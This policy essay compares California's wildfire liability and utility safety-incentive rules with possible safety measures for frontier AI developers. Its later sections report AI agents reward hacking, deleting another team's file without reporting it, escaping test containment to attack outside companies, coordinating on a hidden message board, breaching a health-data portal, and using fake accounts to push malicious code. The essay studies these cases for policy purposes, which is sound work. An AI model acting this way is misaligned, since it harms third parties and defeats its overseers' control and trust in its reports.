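In most years from 2012 to 2017, PG&E paid bonuses for beating its safety goals. In November 2018, one of its power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. The most destructive fires of 2017 and 2018 killed 139 people in all, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy, and investigators traced many of the fires to electrical equipment.

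PG&E's goals may have been honest, even though it paid the bonuses. Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths, and a company can beat its goals for ordinary accidents every year while an old power line wears out.

California also has an unusually strict liability rule called inverse condemnation. The state constitution requires compensation when a public project damages private property, and the courts apply this to private utilities. A company whose line starts a fire must pay for the property damage even if it did nothing wrong. In PBS's *Newsom returns to a defining California fight*, the economist Meredith Fowlie traces the rule to the idea that utilities provide a public service. On that view, customers should share the cost through their rates. But the state's utility regulator, the CPUC, can refuse to let a company collect the money from customers, as it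 did after SDG&E's 2007 fires, and then shareholders pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months after the Camp Fire.

### What a company must show

The Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, a state agency known as Energy Safety, issues the certificates. Under California Legislature's *California § 8389*, the section of the utilities code that sets the conditions, a company must document:

- a wildfire mitigation plan that Energy Safety has approved, covering work such as insulating lines and clearing trees, and evidence that the company is carrying it out
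- its agreement to follow the recommendations of its latest safety culture assessment, a review of how managers and workers treat safety
- a safety committee of board members with relevant experience, and board-level reporting to the regulators
- a pay structure for executives that Energy Safety has approved

The pay structure must use measurable and enforceable targets and limit guaranteed cash. The company must also hold back a significant part of executives' pay for at least three years. The law allows but does not require the structure to make all bonuses depend on safety and to cancel them after a catastrophic fire that kills someone. Energy Safety reviews the structure but does not set or approve actual salaries.

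These conditions are almost entirely process measures. Energy Safety judges a company's progress on its plan by what the company did, not by how many fires its equipment started. The agency says in its *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* that a certificate doesn't mean a company has taken every possible step or even complied fully with its own plan. A certificate lasts 12 months, and the law provides no way to revoke it.

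### What the certificate is worth

After a fire, the company pays the victims' claims and the fund reimburses it. The CPUC later decides whether the company acted as a reasonable utility would have, in good faith and with the information it had at the time. The company must repay the fund only if the CPUC finds that it did not.

Under the California Legislature's *AB1054*, a company without the certificate must prove that it acted reasonably. If it has one, the CPUC presumes that it did unless someone shows otherwise. The certificate may also limit what the company has to repay if it loses.

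An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fire causes $10 billion of damage:

| | Without a certificate | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the CPUC finds the company unreasonable | 50% | 30% |
| Most it would repay | $10 billion | $4 billion |
| Average repayment after a fire | $5 billion | $1.2 billion |

The certificate saves the company $3.8 billion on average if there is a fire. If the yearly chance of such a fire is 1 percent, the certificate is worth $38 million a year, which gives the company a good reason to apply for it.

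The certificate also weakens the company's reason to prevent fires. Suppose the company could save $20 million a year by inspecting its lines less often, which would add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a fire. The extra risk costs it $25 million a year without a certificate, so it keeps inspecting. With a certificate the extra risk costs $6 million, so the cut pays, unless Energy Safety notices and refuses the next certificate. The scheme therefore relies on the agency's inspections to replace some of the deterrence that the fund removes. (The example leaves out criminal charges, damage to the company's reputation and the effect of a fire on its share price.)

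The original fund could pay up to $21 billion in claims. Shareholders contribute half, and customers contribute the other half through a charge of about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. Legislators meant the fund as temporary insurance, to last until 2035 while the companies made their networks safer.

### The Eaton Fire

On January 7, 2025, a fire started during a windstorm in the hills above Altadena, near Los Angeles. The Eaton Fire killed 19 people and destroyed or damaged over 9,000 homes and businesses, according to the Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases the Investigative Reports* (2026). CBS News' *California's Eaton Fire in Altadena sparked by SoCal Edison electric tower* reports that, after 18 months, county and state investigators concluded that electricity had arced on a Southern California Edison transmission tower and thrown hot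 metal onto dry plants below. The investigators identified the arcing as the sole cause but noted the strong gusts as a factor in the disaster, Gorman reports for Reuters.

The tower was part of a line that Edison had not used since 1971. Pedro Pizarro, chief executive of Edison's parent company, Edison International, has said a leading theory is that the idle line briefly became live again. Edison denies negligence and says the wind that day did not reach its threshold for switching off high-voltage lines. But it had fallen behind on transmission maintenance that it had told regulators was needed, according to Petersen's Los Angeles Times article *Edison executive pay soars despite devastating Eaton fire*.

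Insurance Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that more than 32,000 plaintiffs were suing Edison by August 2026. In October a judge ruled that the company must face a jury on a central claim in the lawsuits (Claims Journal, *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire*, 2026). Edison has sued Los Angeles County and other bodies, saying that their negligence caused much of the damage.

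Edison held a certificate when the fire began, so it had met the conditions even though the idle line was still standing. Energy Safety has since issued Edison another certificate. Edison expects the fund to cover most or all of its payments to victims and insurers.

The fund may not be large enough. The California Senate's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, put the fund's assets at just over $14 billion and the cost of the January 2025 fires in the tens of billions. The CPUC's review is also slow. PG&E's testimony for the review of its 2019 Kincade Fire and 2021 Dixie Fire dates from 2025, according to slides by Dixon (2026) of the research organization RAND. Some managers whose decisions are under review may have left by the time the CPUC rules.

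### Bonuses cut, total pay up

In February 2026 Edison International cut the bonuses of its chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, and its utility's two top executives by 40 percent, and those of other senior executives by about 20 percent. The board did not use a safety formula to set the cuts. Pizarro said they were meant to acknowledge a hard time for the community and did not reflect on the company's or the executives' performance, according to Insurance Journal's *Edison Is Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire*.

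Total pay rose anyway, because most of it depends on financial results:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizarro's total pay | about $13.8 million | $16.6 million |
| Total pay of the utility's president | $3.9 million | $6.5 million |
| Edison International's profit | $1,284 million | $4,459 million |
| Profit without exceptional items | $1,900 million | $2,520 million |

The safety part of the formula was small. Energy Safety's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026) reports that safety accounted for 7.3 to 8.1 percent of Edison executives' pay in 2025 and 9.5 to 11.1 percent at SDG&E. Only PG&E included safety in its long-term awards. On pay of $16.6 million, 8 percent is about $1.3 million.

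Edison's equipment started 178 fires in 2024, up from 90 in 2023, and five contractors died, according to Los Angeles Times reporting republished by The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a consumer group. Under Edison's formula, cash bonuses still rose for four of the top five executives, by as much as 17 percent. TURN has repeatedly told regulators that the company's pay committee has too much discretion in setting goals and in deciding whether executives have met them.

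Executives who own shares did lose money after the Eaton Fire. The share price fell from about $80 to $50 within a month, a loss of roughly $11.5 billion across 385 million shares, which is far more than any incentive scheme could have imposed. By March 2026, however, the price had recovered to about $73.

### Why profit tripled

Most of the rise in Edison's profit, which critics of the 2019 law often cite, came from recovering the cost of claims from older fires. Edison had recorded the claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires as losses. In 2025 it gained permission to recover much of that money from customers, and under accounting rules the recovery counted as income. Edison International (2026) reports $1,341 million of claim costs under one settlement and $1,603 million under another, before tax. Exceptional items, mainly these two, account for about 80 percent of the increase in profit. Most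 of the rest came from a rate case decision and lower interest expense.

The wildfire fund did not pay for those fires, because it covers only fires after July 12, 2019. Petersen attributes the profit to the 2019 law's protections and a 13 percent rise in electricity rates. Edison's accounts suggest that the law had a different effect. The company's equipment started a fire that killed 19 people, and it recorded a charge of only $15 million for that fire that year.

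The distinction may not matter much to customers, who are paying for fires that Edison's equipment started seven or eight years earlier while shareholders get back money they had already lost. A company that expects to recover such losses has less to lose financially from the next fire.

### The 2025 law and the 2026 report

The legislature responded to the Eaton Fire with SB 254, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025. The law extended the wildfire fund by ten years, to 2045, and allowed another $18 billion, half from customers and half from shareholders. It also barred the companies from earning a return for shareholders on $6 billion of wildfire investment, on top of $5 billion under the 2019 law. The companies must finance these investments with cheaper debt, which removes much of their usual reason to prefer capital spending. They had warned that such rules could unsettle investors and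 raise their other financing costs.

SB 254 also ordered a study from the fund's administrator, the California Earthquake Authority, which published it in April 2026. The administrator considered doing nothing unsustainable. Its safety options included a binding limit on the fire risk a utility may leave in place, a legal minimum for the share of executive pay that depends on safety, and a confidential reporting system. It also suggested keeping the certificate. Its liability options included ending inverse condemnation for utility fires and stopping insurers from suing utilities to recover what they pay policyholders.

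### The bill that failed

Newsom wanted to bar those insurers' lawsuits, but lawmakers refused. The compromise, SB 492, appeared on August 28, 2026, three days before the end of the session. It would have created a program to pay victims faster and limited the trade in insurers' claims. It would also have required utilities to link executive pay to public safety and barred bonuses for senior executives if their company started a fire that damaged or destroyed at least 500 structures (Good and Hering 2026, *California utility stocks slide on wildfire legislation*).

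Under that rule, Edison's executives would have lost all of their 2025 bonuses instead of 40 percent. Pizarro's 40 percent cut came to over $1 million, so his full bonus was more than $2.5 million. As with deferred pay, the expected loss before a fire would still be small. A maintenance cut that added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophic fire each year would cost such an executive about $2,500 a year on average. The penalty would also have depended on luck, since the same fault on a calm, damp day might burn only a hillside. The rule's advantage was that it took the decision about bonuses away from the board.

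Edison's shares fell by as much as 24 percent on August 31 because the bill did not limit the companies' liability. The next day, the Assembly declined to vote on it, and the shares rose by nearly 9 percent. Petersen and Smith (2026) report in *California lawmakers kill wildfire bill after utility complaints* that the chief executives of Edison and PG&E had written to legislative leaders the day before the bill died, asking for more protection. In late October, Walters (2026) described in *Despite lame duck status, Newsom could take a final shot* speculation that the governor might try again before leaving office in January 2027.

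### Who should carry the risk

Survivors and consumer groups argue that liability makes utilities careful. A coalition argued in a letter publicized by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, that strong liability encourages companies to strengthen their lines and clear vegetation. Fortune (2026) reported that Joy Chen, who leads a network of survivors, called Newsom's plan "a massive transfer of liability" that benefits three for-profit monopolies. TURN's director, Mark Toney, said that if shareholders get a cap on what they pay, customers should too.

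The utilities answer that they can't eliminate the risk. *Wildfire Financial Risks for Utilities* (2025), a white paper from the consultancy Brattle, argues that some risk remains even when a company takes every prudent step. It proposes that customers cover fire losses as a cost of service, as they would a sudden jump in fuel prices during extreme cold. The companies also say that investors will demand a higher return in California or invest elsewhere, and that customers will pay for that. The state firefighters' union supported Newsom's plan, saying the state must balance the stability of utilities and insurers with the recovery of victims.

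Customers pay for wildfire risk whether they or shareholders carry it. Suppose a company has $20 billion of shareholders' equity and a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion fire, so its average loss is $200 million a year. If shareholders carry the risk, they need about one extra percentage point of return, which costs customers $200 million a year. If customers carry it, they pay an average of $200 million a year in claims.

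The two cases differ in who gains from preventing fires. If the company halves the risk, shareholders save $100 million a year in the first case and nothing in the second. The survivors' argument is strongest here, and the comparison with fuel prices is weak, because a utility can remove an unused line but can't change the price of gas. But investors will probably want more than one percentage point, since the loss would come all at once and could wipe them out, and customers would pay the extra every year. Some of the loss would still fall on victims, because a judgment-proof company can't pay for all the harm.

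Moving the cost to insurers would shift some of it to policyholders, who can't prevent the fires either. Insurers warned that Newsom's proposal could raise premiums by as much as 50 percent, though they had an interest in a high estimate. Edison and PG&E also had money at stake, and they partly fund Wildfire Victims First, an advocacy group that called for broader reform, according to Carrier Management.

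### Hawaii's incentives before the Maui fire

Hawaii had one of the most complete performance plans in the United States when fire destroyed much of Lahaina, on Maui, in August 2023. The plan, which took effect in June 2021, raises the company's revenue each year by inflation, less 0.22 percent and a share of promised savings. It also includes a set of performance incentives. The main ones in force by August 2023, from Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *Decision and Order No. 37507* and Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *Performance-based Regulation (PBR) for the Hawaiian Electric Companies*, were:

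| Area | What the incentive covered |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Outages on the network, and outages that start at power plants |
| Customer service | Speed of answering calls |
| New connections | Approving customers' solar panels and other equipment, and finishing studies for large projects on time |
| Clean energy | Reaching renewable energy targets early, and using customers' equipment to support the grid |
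| Meters | Making use of advanced meters |
| Low- and moderate-income customers | Energy savings |
| Cost | Sharing savings on fuel and related costs |

None of these measured fire risk. The commission also had the company report on 11 other areas, such as affordability and greenhouse gases, with no money tied to the results. The area closest to fire risk was "resilience".

The list shows what regulators and interested parties thought important after two and a half years of work on the plan. They tied money to many results that they could count every year, but not to a disaster that they had no yearly count for. The omission doesn't show that the plan contributed to the fire. The plan had been in force for only two years, and a company under ordinary cost-of-service regulation would have had no incentive payment for fire safety either. The commission also let the company request extra money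 for exceptional projects outside the revenue formula.

After the fire, the commission's first changes were to suspend profit sharing, because of the damage to the company's finances, and to suspend the reliability incentives and a fuel-efficiency rule for Maui until June 2024. The current reliability tariff excludes circuits with fire-safety settings. This keeps the company from losing money when it takes precautions, but it doesn't pay the company for reducing the risk of fire.

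### Weather and the fires that did not happen

According to the CPUC's analysis, power lines ignited about 9 percent of California's wildfires from 2011 to 2020 but 36 percent of the most destructive ones. This is probably because strong wind both damages lines and spreads flames. The number of houses that burn in a given year therefore depends heavily on where the sparks fall and on the weather at the time.

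A single catastrophic fire is weak evidence against the 2019 law, just as it doesn't prove that a company is careless. If the law cut a company's yearly chance of such a fire from 20 to 10 percent, the company would still have a 41 percent chance of at least one in five years.

It is just as hard to show that the law did work, because nobody can count the fires that the spending on prevention stopped. Edison has installed more than 7,000 miles of insulated line in areas of high fire risk, over 90 percent of its planned strengthening work. Between 2019 and 2024 the CPUC let the three companies charge customers about $40 billion for preventing fires and paying for them.

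Ignitions are a better measure than disasters because there are many more of them. Edison had 178 in 2024, 39 percent above its five-year average of about 128. If fires started independently at a constant rate, the count would usually fall between about 106 and 150, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 178. But the weather changes from year to year, and some of the rise from 90 may be a return to normal after an unusually quiet year.

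A regulator could remove much of the effect of weather by comparing insulated and bare lines in the same district on the same days. The comparison would need some care, because companies tend to insulate their most dangerous lines first. It would also provide little information about a tower on a line that had carried no power for 50 years.

California officials disagree about whether to attach money to safety performance measures. Energy Safety recommended studying a scheme to tie part of a company's revenue to meeting safety standards. *SB 905* (2026), an Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes performance measures that would include wildfire prevention but could not carry financial incentives. The bill would also tie at least 20 percent of senior managers' pay to electricity costs, more than twice the weight that Edison gave to safety.

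Tying money to ignition counts could discourage utility workers from reporting small fires. Firefighters know about large fires, but when a spark burns a few square yards and goes out, the only people who know may be the utility crew that finds the scorched grass. Energy Safety instead proposed a confidential reporting system modeled on the one NASA runs for American aviation. NASA staff contact the person who reported a problem, write an anonymous version of the report and destroy the original. Under such a system, utility workers could report a fault without risking their own jobs or their colleagues' bonuses.

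## What could be measured as the safety of an AI developer

Power cuts are a good basis for payment because engineers agree on how to count them, customers notice them, past years help predict the next one, and the company can reduce them. A safety measure for a frontier AI developer would have to meet the same conditions. It would also have to be linked to the risk of catastrophe, since the worst failures are the main reason to want such a scheme. No such measure has been agreed on yet. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating the most capable models but isn't releasing it to the public. The candidates are misbehavior in tests, real-world incidents, experts' estimates of the risk, and records of the precautions a company takes.

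### How often models cheat in tests

The closest AI equivalent to SAIDI is probably the cheating rate in *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Cheating, also called reward hacking, is when an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) exploits a loophole instead of doing the job.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the method. Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some of the results for the 20 models were:

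| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The measure does well on two of the conditions. Developers seem able to control the result, since Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. The record also doesn't depend on the developer, because Gray Swan runs the tests and keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. Gray Swan pays for its public tests, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

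It does less well on precision. Gray Swan's confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a regulator would need a dead band of about 3 points on either side to avoid paying for luck. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more often would narrow the interval only up to a limit, because a different set could give a different average.

The scores are also for individual models, whereas a regulator would be paying a company. Google's models in the table range from 8.0 percent (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash). If Google's customers gave 90 percent of their tasks to Neon and 10 percent to Flash, Google's weighted rate would be 13.5 percent, and it could cut that to 8.0 percent by withdrawing Flash, the cheaper model. That might be a real improvement, or customers might switch to another company's cheap model.

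The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got different numbers when it looked for cheating in its own tests, in which models search for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates between 7.8 and 14.1 percent for five models over 475 runs each. AISI counted any step outside the task's rules as cheating. Its automated monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI presents its figures as lower bounds in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Gray Swan and AISI tested mostly different models on different tasks with different definitions, so their numbers can't be combined.

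A good score on one test doesn't carry over to others either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A scheme that paid only for less cheating would not reward that result.

### From a cheating rate to a disaster

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives the argument for caring about small cheats in its title. Faisal cites some evidence for it, research that Anthropic published in August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior. If small cheats and serious misbehavior share a cause, the cheating rate would be a useful precursor, as near misses can be. But Hallowell and colleagues found no link between injury rates and deaths, though injury rates had also seemed a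 reasonable guide to deaths.

Even if the causes are the same, the risk depends not only on the rate but also on how many dangerous tasks the agents do and how often a cheat leads to catastrophe. Suppose an agent cheats in 8 percent of a billion tasks a year, and one cheat in a billion is catastrophic. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.08 a year. Now suppose a more capable model cheats in only 0.8 percent of the same number of tasks, but can defeat better defenses, so one cheat in 10 million is catastrophic. The expected number is 0.8 a year, ten times as many, although the model's test score is ten times better.

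An average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. A model with a cheating rate of 8 percent might cheat occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or every time in two and never in the other 23. The second pattern is safer if those two scenarios involve tidying files and more dangerous if they involve getting around security controls.

Small rates are also hard to measure. If 3,000 runs show no cheating, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.1 percent, and a rate near that limit would still mean about a million cheats in a billion tasks.

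How safely an agent behaves depends at least as much on its setting as on its model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A regulator who tested agents one at a time would therefore measure a cheating rate close to 2 percent, while a customer running a large team of them might see a rate closer to 44 percent. Models may also recognize a test and behave better in it. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or improved training explains why newer models did better in one of AISI's tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos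 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety test can also reward a developer for making its models more capable rather than safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of models a capability score based on ordinary tests of ability, then checked how closely the models' results on each safety test correlated with it. Many safety tests correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on such a test by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. A regulator that paid for higher scores would then be paying the company for what it was already doing, and arguably for increasing the danger.

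Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, by contrast, got worse as models improved, because more capable models can give more information that would help someone build a weapon. Tying payments to those scores would penalize a company for making its models more capable in general.

The newer tests of behavior seem to avoid this problem to some extent. AISI found no clear trend in cheating as capability rose, and concluded that how a developer trains its models matters more. But in Gray Swan's results, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models, so the ranking could reflect better safety training, greater ability or both. A regulator could compare models of similar ability from one company, much as it would compare utilities with similar networks, but it would have few such models.

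Separating a safety score from capability only keeps a scheme from paying for capability instead of safety. AISI points out that a stronger model might cheat no more often than a weaker one and still do more harm, because it may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. Payments based on the rate of cheating would not reflect that added harm.

### Counting incidents

One advantage of measuring incidents is that they happened in the real world. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In the best-known case, agents taking a cybersecurity test in July broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, according to Faisal.

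OpenAI's staff didn't notice the board for weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents used it throughout May and June, and that they broke out again, undetected, two days after staff had cleaned up the first breakout.

Governments have depended on companies to tell them about incidents. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If Australia had paid developers for each quarter without an incident, it would have paid OpenAI for the quarter of the breach.

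OpenAI also chose not to publish some incidents. Its agents took over a German-language wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company later said it hadn't disclosed this because the event resembled ones it had already shared, and that it was "past time" to set standards for what to share. A few days later, outside researchers said the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

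There is no accepted way to decide what one incident is. The 1,200 agents could count as one incident, as two if each breakout is counted, or as 1,200 if each misbehaving agent is. One entry in the OECD's public database, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), covers breaches at two companies, Hugging Face and Modal. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents that were different kinds of failure. Engineers solved the same problem for SAIDI with definitions. Somebody could do the same for AI incidents, though a power cut is much simpler to define.

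The reporting problem is harder, and it resembles the one with PG&E's leaks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking developers by this list would make Anthropic look the most dangerous, mainly because it disclosed the most.

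The count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. It then found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the search had missed. It widened the search to 481 million records and used its Claude model to review 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no others as serious. A developer that had stopped after the first search would have reported 25 percent fewer incidents.

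Those four incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. In a separate case, AISI deliberately allowed internet access during its own cybersecurity testing. In 9 of the 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. If a regulator charged companies per incident, the easiest way to avoid the charge would be to run fewer dangerous-capability tests, or not to let outside institutes run them.

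User reports could provide a check on AI companies' own records, as customers' reports of power cuts do for utilities. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which a language model rated 121, or 3.4 percent, as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and there is no count of the tasks the agents completed without trouble. If use of agents doubles in a year and complaints rise by half, the agents may well have become more reliable.

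### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four types of incident:

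- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

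A catastrophic risk here is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the list therefore covers disasters and injuries, and in most years nearly every company will have none to report. The Medicare breach would probably not have counted, because no one was reported hurt. OpenAI's secret message board might count under the last item, but the developer is the first to decide whether an incident shows a materially higher risk.

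The reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. The law also exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous yearly summaries. This may encourage candor, as it does in aviation, but nobody outside the government could use the summaries to compare companies.

Other governments have similar rules. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

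These laws were designed to warn the authorities. A regulator that wanted to tie payments to the number of incidents would need a lower threshold, so that the count wasn't almost always zero, and a way of finding incidents that doesn't rely on the company.

### Asking experts how large the risk is

A regulator could ask independent experts to estimate the risk directly instead of counting events. Some of this already happens. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. The company now publishes such reports regularly, and METR reviews parts of them.

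The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models with aims their developer didn't intend) was unlikely as of July. The argument is a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the company's checks would probably have revealed severe hidden misalignment.

METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

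This matters for any scheme that sets a benchmark from past results. Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe happens only if the model attempts something catastrophic, it is able to carry it out, and the safeguards fail to stop it.

| | Current model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that the model is able | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 50% | 50% |
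| Yearly risk | 0.005% | 0.25% |

The risk rises fiftyfold, although the company has been exactly as careful as before. It would rise much less if good safeguards had been keeping it low. A model with a 50 percent chance of being able to cause the harm, and safeguards that fail 1 percent of the time, also has a yearly risk of 0.005 percent. Doubling that chance would only double the risk, provided the safeguards work as well against the stronger model.

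Past performance predicts future performance better for a utility than for an AI developer. ComEd's last five years are a reasonable baseline for its next four because most of its wires will still be there. An AI developer replaces its main product several times a year, usually with a more capable one. Anthropic's report cites experience with earlier models as one argument that the current ones are safe, but it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

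Experts have already had trouble keeping up with changes of this kind. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from AI automating research was very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. In November, METR reviewed the August version in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

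Expert judgment has the most direct link to catastrophe of any candidate, since experts are asked about catastrophe itself. But a payment has to be based on a number, and these reviews describe risk in words such as "low". Even if the experts gave numbers, a year without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of which expert was right. Reviewers of AI risk can't check their predictions against actual failures every year, as a network company can for its transformers.

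The reviewer also depends on the company for information. METR based its October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for the November review. But the NRC's objection to tying payments to its inspectors' ratings applies here too, since staff might show reviewers less if a poor rating cost the company money.

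### Whether the company followed its procedures

With process measures, a regulator does not need to estimate the risk. Developers already have procedures that a regulator could check. The best known are safety frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it will look for and what it will do if a model reaches them. SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and follow it. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, including whether outside evaluators took part.

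A safety case is more demanding. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's chain of claims is close to one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

These measures meet most of the conditions well. The company fully controls whether it carries out a review, there is a record every year, and the benchmark is that every model gets a review. But the details are hard to agree on because each company wrote its own procedures. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that companies typically begin by choosing the worst outcomes they want to prevent, and can do so in several ways. So two companies could both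 comply perfectly with their own frameworks while guarding against different things.

A company can also rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among its changes. The updates may be justified, since the old thresholds may have been badly drawn. But a regulator who paid a company for staying within its own limits would give it a reason to loosen them.

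The weakest part of a checklist is its link to catastrophe. Anthropic would have received full marks on a checklist in February for publishing a risk report, even though METR thought the report didn't support its conclusion. California's wildfire certificates have the same weakness, and Edison held one when the Eaton Fire started. A regulator could also require a reviewer to accept the report's argument, but the measure would then depend on expert judgment again.

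Audits depend on auditors who are free to report bad news. Most auditors are small nonprofits, and many of their potential donors and employers are AI companies or their staff. The evaluator Transluce states in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 38 percent of its 2025 revenue was donations from OpenAI and Anthropic employees, mostly Anthropic's. It took nothing from the companies themselves and lets no funder control its findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the industry's shared standard for independence, which Transluce follows. He argues that it overlooks an evaluator's recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers from one, and that it can't stop evaluators from worrying that a harsh report will lose them future access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises similar doubts about whether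 Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will provide meaningful oversight. None of this shows that any evaluation was biased, but more would be at stake if money depended on the result.

### Why AI might be easier to measure than a grid

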